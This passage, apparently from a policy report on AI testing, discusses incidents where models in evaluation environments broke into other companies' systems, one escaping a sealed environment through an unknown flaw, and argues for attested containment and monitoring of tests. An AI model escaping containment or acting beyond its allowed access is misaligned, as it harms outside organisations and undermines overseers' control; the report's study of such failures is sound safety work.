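Anthropic also had to revise its account. In July it reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 test runs, and judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In July, it could safely have attested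 only to which transcripts it had searched and how. Its count of three came from an incomplete search, and its view of what the models believed was a guess based largely on what they had written.

The open connection was in Irregular's environment, so a compute provider could not have detected it from its own records. The provider would have needed a statement from Irregular or from an auditor who had inspected the setup. A single inspection at Irregular might have protected several developers. Nolan reports that a Meta model also broke into another company's systems after the same kind of misconfiguration at Irregular.

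Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include checking that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirming that tasks are solvable, stating limits as instructions and monitoring the test as it runs. Before its next training run, Anthropic could attest which evaluators have made this commitment, and the evaluators could confirm it.

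Even a correct statement about the network doesn't guarantee containment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped from a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests and counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Developers can only predict that a model will not get out, so their plan should state whether each test will have internet access and who can stop the test.
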